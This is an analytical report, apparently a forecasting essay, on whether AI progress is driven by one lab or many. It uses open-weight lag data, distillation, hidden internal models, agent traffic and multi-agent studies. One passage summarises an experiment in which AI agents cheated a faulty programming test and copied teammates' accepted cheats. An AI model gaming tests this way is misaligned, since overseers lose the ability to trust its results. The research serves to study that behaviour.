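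On 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight release. A lag measured this way grows by one day each day until a stronger open-weight model comes out, then drops. If each new open-weight leader arrives 64 days behind and the next one comes 100 days later, the lag averages 64 + 100/2 = 114 days. Reports of 64 days and of nearly four months could then both be correct. Epoch's estimate from May is an average over days, so it includes the wait between releases, whereas Raschka's launch figures leave it out.

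The lag measured at launch also depends heavily on which closed model scores just above the follower. On Raschka's scale, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. In Epoch's September scores, the first closed model to match it was o1, which was 34 days older. R1 scored about three points above o1-mini and three below o1. If R1 had scored just over three points lower, a difference about the size of the error in the scores, the lag would have been 130 days. For the same reason, a small improvement can cut a follower's measured lag by months.

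#### Public and private tests

Tuning a model to a benchmark is harder when the questions are secret. An analysis of 17 benchmarks from the first half of 2026 found that open-weight models trailed closed models by about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model crossing a threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same one.

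Tuning may explain the difference, but some of it may come from how the tests are run. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions private, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some private benchmarks also aren't fully private, and their questions are more likely to have reached the closed labs, which would make those labs look further ahead. Private tests are probably still the better guide, because followers have a much stronger incentive to tune to well-known public tests. A lag of eight months would give a leader more time to use its discoveries before others had anything similar.

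#### Cybersecurity

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on its cyber tests. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

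By October the lag was six to seven months on Epoch's cyber version of the ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The two estimates use different tests, but the timing probably explains part of the difference. In July, GLM-5.2 was compared with closed models from February and earlier. The next models to match were two from April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which set a much harder target with some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* summarises another study from earlier in 2026, in which GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

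#### Chinese models

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so people sometimes use the open-weight lag to measure how far China trails the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average is longer than Epoch's open-weight lag, probably because Meta, an American company, had some of the best open-weight models until mid-2024. Raschka found that by December 2026 the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

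### Reading the lag and the gap together

A lag in months and a gap in points can move in opposite directions. If the frontier rises steadily,

gap = frontier speed × lag

When the frontier advances 2 points a month, a follower with a four-month lag is 8 points behind. If the frontier speeds up to 4 points a month, the same lag means a gap of 16 points, and a gap of 8 points means a lag of two months. Someone who looks only at the gap in points could conclude that the follower is losing ground, even though it still reaches each level four months after the frontier does.

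Epoch's figures from May seem to imply that the ECI frontier moves 2 points a month, since 8 points divided by four months is 2. The frontier has actually moved about 1.2 points a month. But the four-month lag uses the generous rule for catching up, while the 8-point gap is a plain difference between scores. With the stricter lag of six months, the implied speed is 1.3 points a month, much closer to the measured one. The formula should therefore be used with a lag and a gap that follow the same rule.

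In the table, the lag starts at four months and the gap at 8 points, and the frontier's speed then doubles from 2 to 4 points a month. Each cell gives the lag and the gap.

| Months after the frontier speeds up | Follower keeps its old pace | Follower doubles its pace four months later | Follower doubles its pace at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months, 8 points | 4 months, 8 points | 4 months, 8 points |
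| 2 | 4 months, 12 points | 4 months, 12 points | 2 months, 8 points |
| 4 | 4 months, 16 points | 4 months, 16 points | 2 months, 8 points |
| 8 | 6 months, 24 points | 4 months, 16 points | 2 months, 8 points |
| 12 | 8 months, 32 points | 4 months, 16 points | 2 months, 8 points |

Under single-lab acceleration, the lag and the gap should both keep growing, as they do when the follower keeps its old pace. Under common-cause acceleration, the gap should stay steady and the lag should shorten, because a new supply of chips reaches everyone at about the same time. Distributed acceleration can produce a steady lag with a wider gap if ideas take a few months to spread, or a steady gap with a shorter lag if they spread almost immediately. If both shrink, the follower is moving faster than the leader, which is evidence against single-lab acceleration but could be ordinary catching up.

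For the first four months after the leader speeds up, a follower's lag stays the same whether or not the follower will later speed up too, because it is still passing levels that the leader reached before the change. If the frontier sped up in late 2025 and open-weight developers were about six months behind, their lag could only begin to distinguish the hypotheses in spring 2026. Most of Epoch's January–May window is therefore too early to help.

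A measured lag also gives only the age of the closed models that the follower has just matched, so it doesn't measure how long today's leader will stay ahead. In the fourth month of the example, the follower is 16 points behind. At its old pace of 2 points a month, it would need eight months to reach the leader's present level, twice the measured lag. Averages over completed catch-ups leave out the levels that followers haven't reached yet, which is where an acceleration shows up first.

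#### The record since 2024

The ECI frontier has already sped up once by about this much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. The next table uses Epoch's September 2026 scores for models that were the best open-weight release at the time they came out. Each lag follows the strict rule, so it is measured from the first closed model that scored at least as high.

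| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | Gap to the frontier, in points | Lag, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 34 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 204 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 173 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 153 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 210 |
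| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 133 |

The gap and the lag both grew between January 2025 and June 2026. The analysis of public and private benchmarks found much the same, with the lag shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and longer since. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all led during those months, so the pattern suggests that well-funded closed labs as a group, rather than a single lab, have a growing advantage over everyone else. That advantage could come from their chips as easily as from their discoveries.

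Kimi K3 then halved the gap and cut the lag by more than a third within a month. Whether open-weight models have kept up with the frontier since DeepSeek-R1 depends on this one release. Through GLM-5.2, they gained about 9 points a year, clearly slower than the frontier. Including K3 raises that to about 12, nearly the frontier's rate.

Later launches favour the second reading. On Raschka's scale, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Both are recent enough to reflect a speed-up that began in late 2025. Taken at face value, the shrinking lag is evidence against any closed lab pulling away. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind at launch, so Moonshot's short lag does not extend to open-weight developers in general.

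### Followers that train on the leader's outputs

A follower can also stay close behind the leader through distillation, which means sending a large number of prompts to the leader's model and training its own model to produce similar answers. The leader may have used a great deal of computation on trial and error before its model could solve hard problems. The follower gets worked solutions for the price of the queries, and needs only a base model good enough to learn from them.

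Suppose a leader gains 2 points a month from its own discoveries, and a follower discovers nothing but copies everything four months later. The lag stays at four months even if the leader doubles its speed, because the follower does the same four months later, as in the middle column of the table above. On a chart, this looks the same as an industry whose members share ideas. But if the leader stopped improving, the follower would improve for four more months and then stop too. Improvements pass between organisations here, but only one produces them, so the acceleration still comes from one lab.

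A short lag is much weaker evidence for distributed acceleration if followers can copy the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing a steady four-month lag is 0.7 under distributed acceleration. If the chance under single-lab acceleration were 0.1, seeing the lag would favour distributed acceleration by seven to one. If copying raised that chance to 0.6, the ratio would fall to about 1.2 to one.

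Kimi K3 is the most prominent suspected case of 2026. The White House accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Claude Fable 5 and threatened sanctions. The timing partly fits the accusation. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, so few outsiders could collect its answers, and the best open-weight score rose by one point between 20 April and 16 June. Fable 5 became public on 9 June, and K3 appeared 37 days later with a score more than five points above GLM-5.2's.

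Other Chinese models improved over the same months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.2 in April, and its August version scored 155.2. Alibaba's best model went from 153.6 in May to 156.4 in early August. This simultaneous rise could have come from several companies training on the same American models, from shared research, or from a new supply of chips.

There are good reasons to doubt that Fable 5 explains most of K3's score. K3 scored five points below Fable 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's score in March. Moonshot could also have trained on answers from GPT-5.5, which was public from April, or found better methods itself. Thirty-seven days is enough to add distilled data late in training, but probably not to build the whole model.

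Distillation is also an ordinary technique that companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that an open letter supporting open-weight models asks policymakers not to conflate legitimate distillation with unlawful extraction. The legitimate use makes copying harder for outsiders to establish, because evidence that a lab distils doesn't show whose model it distilled.

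Better evidence would come from moments when copying becomes difficult. If a leader withdraws its best model or blocks the accounts that collect answers in bulk, followers that depend on that model should slow down within a few months, while those making their own discoveries should keep advancing. A follower that overtakes every model it could learn from, and stays ahead on private tests, must be contributing something itself. The distributed position would have even stronger support if the leaders' next models used methods the follower had published, because ideas would then be flowing both ways. The same checks would be needed for closed labs, which can also distill each other's models.

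### Models that outsiders can't test

Every lag above starts when a closed lab releases a model. The lab may have been using that model, or a better one, for months before then. For a follower that publishes its best model immediately, the public lag is therefore a lower bound on the true one. More generally,

true lag = public lag + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its model back

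Suppose a follower releases a matching model four months after the leader. If the leader had already used its model internally for three months, the true lag is seven months. If the follower also held its model back for three months, the two delays cancel and the true lag is four months. The lag between public releases could therefore overstate or understate the true lag between two closed labs. For open-weight models, it is more likely to understate the lag, since their developers have fewer reasons to hold back a finished model. Epoch gives unreleased closed models as one reason its open-weight estimate may be too low.

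Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case from 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the model in April, partners in its Project Glasswing programme were already using it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's first public model of the same class, Fable 5, came out on 9 June. In late April, OpenAI's public lead over Anthropic was 5.8 points, one of the largest in the series. But Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 162, so the public standings had the two companies in the wrong order, at least in cybersecurity.

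Outsiders can't always measure a model's full ability, even after its release. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5. When those safeguards flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Most evaluators used the programming interface, where a flagged request could be refused instead. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5 independently.

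How much this lowers a score depends on how the evaluator handles the flagged tasks. Suppose the full model would solve 60% of them and Opus 4.8 would solve 50%. The total score falls by 0.8 percentage points if Opus 4.8 answers them instead, or by 4.8 points if the evaluator counts each refusal as a failure. A 4.8-point loss could change the order of the leading labs, and it would make followers look closer than they are.

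If labs hold models back for longer and longer before release, the public frontier's measured speed will be lower than the true speed of internal progress. A constant delay doesn't have this effect, because it moves the whole line later by the same amount. Suppose labs waited two months before release at the start of a year and five months at the end. The public frontier would cover only nine months of internal progress, so its measured speed would be three quarters of the true speed. A lab that accelerated by a third while lengthening its delay this way would appear not to have accelerated. This is a serious problem for any test of the single-lab position, because a lab may have more reason to keep its internal models private as they become stronger.

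Evaluators could correct for this if labs recorded the day their staff first used each model and let outsiders score it with the safeguards off. METR's visit to Anthropic covered unreleased models, but only at that company, so it can't be used to measure the lag between companies. Without such records, the close race of October 2026 shows only how near the released models were to each other. At the frontier's recent pace, holding a model back for three months hides 3.5 points of progress, more than separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that month, and at twice that pace it would hide seven points.

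## What agent traffic can and cannot show

Outsiders can count the requests that AI systems send to websites, even though they can't test the models that labs keep to themselves. These counts have grown quickly. Whether that growth is evidence of distributed acceleration depends on what the agents are doing and whose models they run.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that in 2026, non-human traffic passed half of all internet traffic for the first time. It presents this as a milestone for agents, but non-human traffic includes every program that requests web pages automatically, such as search engines, price trackers, and programs that send spam or try to break into accounts.

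### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

AI companies run several kinds of bot. A training crawler downloads pages in bulk to train future models. A search crawler builds an index that a chatbot can search later. A fetcher opens a particular page because a user has just asked about it, and an agent can also act on the page, such as by placing an order. When someone asks a chatbot for children's skis 145 cm long, a search crawler may already have indexed the shops. A fetcher then checks which ones have that size, and an agent buys a pair.

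In June 2026, 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could sort by purpose were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. More than 36% came from mixed-use crawlers, which may collect pages for search, agents and training at once, so the true share for training could be between 52% and about 88%. These figures cover only crawler requests, not all bot traffic.

Akamai (2026), which runs a similar network, found that AI bot traffic had more than quadrupled since it began tracking it. In the last quarter of 2025, training crawlers sped up sharply while fetchers and search crawlers slowed down. Agent traffic has fallen in nearly every industry since Cyber Week, the shopping period in late November. Akamai attributes the fall to websites whose product details are too vague for agents to act on, but the end of the shopping season seems a simpler explanation, since retail accounts for much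 of the traffic. Total AI bot traffic rose while agent traffic fell, so the total is a poor substitute for a count of agents.

Some of the published growth figures are also inconsistent. Akamai reports that daily AI bot requests rose by 185 million, to 1.42 times their earlier level, across all its customers, and by 203 million, to 1.25 times their earlier level, among the top 20. This implies that requests started at about 440 million a day for all customers and 812 million for the top 20, but 20 customers can't receive more traffic than all customers together. Swapping the two growth factors would make the figures consistent.

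A network company first identifies a bot by the name it sends with each request. The company can then check whether the request came from an internet address that the bot's owner has published, and look for inhuman behaviour, such as opening hundreds of pages a minute. These methods work well for crawlers that send their real names, but badly for an agent that operates an ordinary browser on its user's laptop, because its requests look much like the user's own. The company also can't infer the number of agents from the number of requests, since one agent might open two pages and another two thousand.

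### Why more traffic barely changes the odds

If agent traffic doubled in a year, the likelihood ratios would all be close to 1, because the doubling would be about equally likely under all three explanations. Under distributed acceleration, traffic would grow because many organisations run agents. Under single-lab acceleration, it would grow because the leading lab sells access to its model and millions of customers use it to run agents. Under common-cause acceleration, cheaper chips would have the same effect.

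Most of this traffic has nothing to do with AI research. An agent that compares 50 hotels adds 50 requests to the count without improving any model. Traffic from training crawlers is more relevant because it shows that somebody is gathering data. But these crawlers may download the same unchanged pages repeatedly, and Weiss and colleagues complain that indiscriminate crawling wastes computing power.

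A lab's internal agents hardly appear in web traffic because they mostly read and write files on the company's own machines. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, use would grow 64-fold in six months, and almost none of the increase might appear in Cloudflare's data. Web counts therefore leave out the activity that matters most to the view that acceleration comes from one lab.

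Traffic counts also miss some outside contributions. A developer might download an open-weight model once, spend three months making it cheaper to run, and publish the method. That work could matter more to AI progress than a billion agent visits to online shops, but it would add only a few requests to the count.

### Tokens and the capacity to run agents

Token counts come closer to measuring work, because a model produces tokens whether it is browsing a shop or debugging a training run. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, many people and companies want to run more AI than they can.

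*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The growth rates differ because raw calculating speed is only one limit on running a model. The index Li developed for such comparisons in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) also includes memory and communication between chips.

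Much more capacity to run agents is on the way. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. They concluded that two years of production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone this.

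These estimates have the same weakness as web traffic. More capacity lets one lab run more research agents, and it lets thousands of companies run their own agents. As a shared input, it could also speed up every lab at once. Knowing that the world can run 100 million agents doesn't help much without knowing how many of them do AI research, and for whom.

Figures on who controls the capacity are more useful. Epoch AI finds that the top labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, but that OpenAI and Anthropic expanded faster than the industry in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. If it kept growing at that rate while the world's grew 2.6-fold a year, OpenAI's share would rise by about 54% a year, and a hypothetical share of 10% would reach 36% after three years. A larger share would make it easier for one lab to pull ahead, but it wouldn't be strong evidence that one had,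 because a lab can spend most of its compute on serving customers.

### Exchanges between organisations

Agents from different organisations also deal with one another directly, and records of those exchanges would be better evidence than page requests. A useful record would include which organisation supplied something, which received it, and whether the receiver used it to build better AI. Without knowing how the receiver used it, an analyst could not distinguish routine purchases, such as office supplies, from collaboration on AI research.

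The records would also need to identify the model that each agent runs on, which a website usually can't tell from a request. Suppose that 1,000 companies sell agents, and that 50% of the agents use lab A's model, 30% use lab B's and 20% use lab C's. Economists often summarise such shares with the formula 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …), which gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. Here the result is 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 2.6, so although 1,000 companies sell agents, the supply of models is about as concentrated as if two or three equal-sized labs shared it.

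Weighting each agent by how much AI research it does would be better for studying AI acceleration. A low result would be some evidence that the acceleration comes from one lab, but weaker evidence if the companies could easily switch models.

Even a complete record of exchanges wouldn't prove that the exchanges caused anything. Two labs may trade tools but improve in the same month because both received new chips. Vaid (2026) used experiments to address this kind of problem in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, although the behaviour that spread was cheating rather than useful discoveries.

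Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Agents could read their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That difference might exaggerate teammates' influence, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may tempt the others too. So Vaid also showed agents identical cheats with different labels. When the label included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Nothing else had changed, so the line must have caused the drop. Copying also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat.

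A similar experiment could test whether discoveries help other organisations. Researchers could give 60 teams the same AI research problem and randomly divide them into three groups. The first would get another lab's notes, the second would learn only that the other lab had succeeded, and the third would get nothing. If the first group improved its model sooner than the second, the method in the notes would have helped. If the second improved sooner than the third, just knowing that a solution exists would have helped. Labs could run this with old discoveries they no longer need to protect, as long as the teams' models hadn't learned them in training.

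### Teams and single agents at equal compute

If improvements come from interaction, a group of agents should beat its best member when both have the same compute. Experiments often give the group more. Five agents that debate for two rounds produce ten answers, and they also have to read one another's. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers from a single agent would use the same number of tokens:

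k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A fair comparison for the debate is therefore one agent that answers 20 times and submits its most common answer.

Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent can depend on how the single agent is allowed to answer. In a set of 14 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a five-agent debate 71.5%, and a vote among the five independent answers the debaters gave before debating 74.7%. Skipping the debate would also have used less compute. Across nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below single agents that could answer repeatedly or had a matched budget.

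Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team writes after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Summaries of a document can lose information about the answer, but they can't contain more than the document did. In tests with three families of models, a single agent matched or beat the teams on questions that require several linked facts, except when the token budget was too small for useful reasoning. Real models do overlook things in long or confusing material, so a team that divides it up well can sometimes catch up.

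This argument assumes that one agent can read everything, which isn't true of separate companies with private data. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's counterexample, three companies each hold a secret number, 0 or 1, and want to know whether the total is odd. One company alone, or two that share their numbers, can only guess, but all three together can be certain. Private knowledge is therefore a good reason to expect exchanges between organisations to help, but agents have to use it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among debating agents in a real test with four possible answers, the agents did worse than random guessing.

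Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent also depends on the type of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 arrangements of agents with matched compute. The best team improved on a single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, the worst team did 70% worse than a single agent. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could already solve about 45% of the tasks. AI research includes both kinds of work, since a lab can run 50 experiments side by side but must often see the results before choosing the next 50.

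#### Speed without extra accuracy

Most of the models in these studies had no special training in teamwork. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a small organisation, in which a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists. On difficult mathematical proofs, the organisation scored 39.0% and a single agent scored 23.8%. But when the single agent had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the organisation, it scored 38.8%. Across the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat an ordinary single agent, making the single agent think for longer achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain.

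The organisation was much faster, though, needing 48 minutes per proof by the paper's calculation, compared with 132 for the single agent that thought for longer. That matters for acceleration because a lab that gets its results faster can start its next experiments sooner. But every member of the organisation ran the same model, so a single lab could get all of this benefit on its own.

Larger groups also use extra compute to save time. *Agensh* (2026) gave groups of different sizes six hours to reproduce complex software. One agent passed 19.3% of the tests and 128 agents passed 28.8%, which is about half again as many for up to 128 times the agent labour. In a physics search, *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) found that swarms of five did at least as well per token as agents working alone. Swarms of 18 and 48 did worse than the isolated agents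 on the same number of tokens, and reached their best results only after using several times as many. The five-agent result is encouraging for teamwork, but it comes from only two physical models.

#### Teams of different models

Teams of different models are more relevant to distributed acceleration, because organisations might contribute skills that one developer's copies lack. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models together for four rounds of discussion and measured the relative synergy gap:

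gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

If a team's best member answers 80% of questions correctly and the team answers 68%, the relative gap is 12 / 80 = 15%. On five hard benchmarks, the gaps ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. Telling a team which member was the expert didn't close the gap, because the models tended to compromise with weaker members instead of deferring to the expert. Some teams included much older models, so better models may cooperate more sensibly.

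Combining answers without discussion seems to work better. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models. Three rounds of debate did no better than a vote among nine separate answers from the same mix of models, but votes from several different small models substantially beat the best single model. In forecasting, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro, which makes similar predictions, helped only a little. Adding a less similar model, specially trained for the purpose, helped more than four times as much.

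That less similar model was a modified version of an open-weight model from OpenAI. Outsiders had added something the leading models lacked, but they had built on a leading lab's work and might not keep up without its next open-weight release.

These results modestly support the distributed position where organisations have different information or make different mistakes. They give little support to the idea that agents become more capable just by communicating. None of the experiments compared a mix of frontier models from several labs with one lab's best model on AI research, so they don't show whether such a mix would speed up AI progress.

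### Recognising a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues propose several ways to tell whether general intelligence has appeared in a network of agents. The network should routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest measuring how often new collaborations produce new capabilities, and looking for stable groups of agents that exchange large amounts of information. Because general intelligence might develop gradually in a network, they suggest following trends as well as watching for a threshold.

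For example, observers might give a hypothetical network of eight agents 100 tasks from many fields. Working separately, the agents solve 75 different tasks between them, and the best agent solves 60. Working together, they solve 83, including 71 of those 75 and 12 that none of them could solve alone. The team therefore solves 23 more tasks than its best member, 11 by choosing the right agent and 12 through collaboration.

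Next, the observers give the best agent as much compute as the whole team used. It now solves 79 tasks, including nine of the 12 that had seemed to require collaboration. Only the other three are still evidence that the team can do something its best agent can't do alone. If the test had limited each agent to a single short attempt, the team would have looked far more capable than its members.

The observers also track new partnerships. In January, ten pairs of agents work together for the first time, and one pair can do something that no agent or group could do before. In June, four out of ten new pairs can. If the January and June pairs are equally varied and use the same models, the network is getting better at producing new abilities from new partnerships. If every agent received a better model in May, the better model is probably the reason for the increase.

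Eight agents can form 28 pairs. Five of the agents form ten of those pairs among themselves, and nine of the ten (90%) exchange work every week, compared with four of the other 18 (22%). If this pattern lasts for months while individual tasks start and finish, the five agents are a stable, dense cluster of the kind that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

All of this could happen inside one company, so the observers still need to know who owns the five agents and what models they run. Suppose the agents belong to four companies but all use lab A's model. The observers replace that model with the best alternatives from other labs and repeat the tasks. If the score falls from 83 to 58 and stays there, lab A is essential, however many companies take part. If the score falls only to 80, no single lab seems essential to the network. Even then, the network contributes to AI acceleration only if some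 of those 80 tasks help build better AI.

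## Whether outside use and research feed back into AI progress

A network of agents can do useful work across the economy for years without making AI any better. Outside work speeds up AI only if a lab releases a capability, outsiders adopt it and get better results, and an AI developer uses some of those results, such as an algorithm, a tool, a dataset or a chip design.

Each link adds a delay that someone could measure.

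| Link | Start of the delay | End of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A lab's staff start using a model | Outsiders can use it |
| Adoption | Outsiders can use the model | Half of the relevant research groups use it every week |
| Better work | A group starts using the model | The group gets more or better results at the same cost |
| Uptake | The group publishes a result | An AI developer uses the result in a new model or chip |

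Suppose these delays are four, three, six and twelve months. Outside work then leads to better AI 25 months after the lab first used the model. Forethought estimates that the main delay in a lab's own software loop is about three months, so the lab could complete that loop eight times in the meantime.

Outside work can still matter when the delay is long, because results that outsiders got with earlier models keep arriving. But a long delay limits what outside use of AI can explain. If the delay was 25 months, outside use could have contributed to Anthropic's speed-up in October 2025 only through models that a lab already had in September 2023. If the delay was five months, models from May 2025 could have contributed too.

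### From release to better work

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts GPT-4's release 218 days after its training ended. It assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable 5. The release delay may have shortened, but this comparison covers only two models and relies on an assumed date, so it can't establish a trend.

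Customers can adopt a product quickly once it works well. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Outsiders also build with AI. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of its 2026 AI Index, counts 5.58 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. Neither figure shows how many of these customers and builders do AI research, or whether they get more of it done.

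Heavy use may not improve results at first. In what economists call the productivity J-curve, measured productivity dips after firms adopt a major new technology and rises only later. Firms spend time training staff and reorganising work, and ordinary statistics count that time as an input but don't count the new skills and methods as output.

For example, a chip-design team might produce 20% less for six months while it rebuilds its work around agents, then 30% more than before. By the end of month six it has lost 1.2 months' worth of output and needs four more months to make that up. Someone who measured the team in month three would conclude that agents slow down chip design.

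In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that this kind of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society, even though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies found faster ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption trails invention by decades in safety-critical uses.

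This seems right about hospitals, but it applies less well to AI research. An outside researcher doesn't need a regulator's permission to use a new agent, and the result is often code that a lab can try the same week. Average adoption across the economy would therefore overstate how long outside research takes to feed back into AI progress. It would be better to measure adoption by the research groups whose results AI developers use. The argument about slow adoption applies more strongly to feedback through chips, since factories are slow to change.

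Slow AI adoption outside the labs would make single-lab acceleration more plausible only if the labs adopt AI faster. They probably do, because their staff get each model first and know it well. But labs also face organisational delays, because their staff still have to agree on priorities and share chips.

### Data and money from customers

Customers can help improve AI without publishing anything. One argument for distributed progress is that AI needs practice to become good at most jobs, and labs don't have the necessary data. On this view, labs would have to deploy their models widely and learn from the results, which would be slow. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a strong version of this argument, in which AI needs millions of worked examples of every job and collecting them takes years or decades. Forethought concludes that such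 shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

Even if the data argument is correct, it doesn't establish distributed acceleration. Suppose 10,000 firms use one lab's model and let the lab train on their corrections. All the firms contribute, but the lab combines the data, trains the next model and decides who gets it. If the lab closed, the firms would be left with scattered records. The lab with the most customers could also learn the most and move further ahead.

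Wide use of AI may also speed up AI progress by paying for one lab's chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, and revenue from customers can help fund that growth.

### Outside technical work in 2026

Results that outsiders publish and any developer can use would be better evidence for the distributed position. Three projects from 2026 come close, though none clearly improved AI.

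*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that runs small AI experiments and writes papers about them. With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. Reviewers knew that a few submissions came from AI, but not which ones. The researchers withdrew all the AI-generated papers after the review, regardless of what the reviewers decided. The project therefore tested whether AI can carry out the steps of research, and the papers were never meant to add to what AI developers know.

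Kapoor and colleagues describe a harder test in which frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with a checkable answer, where AI has improved rapidly. They describe these as first results and plan to repeat the test with better models.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reports an experiment that used only public methods and datasets. Patel and Han took one model recipe and one dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The study might help developers decide where to look for gains, but it didn't introduce a new method. Its largest training runs used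 about 10^19 operations, at least a million times fewer than were used to train a frontier model of 2025.

Patel and Han's result is more encouraging for outsiders than the experiment itself, because public datasets account for most of the measured gain, and someone with a modest budget can test a new way of filtering web pages. They also repeat Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many such improvements by trial and error. But they warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer data too.

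The public recipes and datasets together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, compared with a common estimate of about 3 times for the field. The difference might come from secret progress, or from progress that appears only at larger scales or on harder tests than Patel and Han used.

### Where the methods in open models came from

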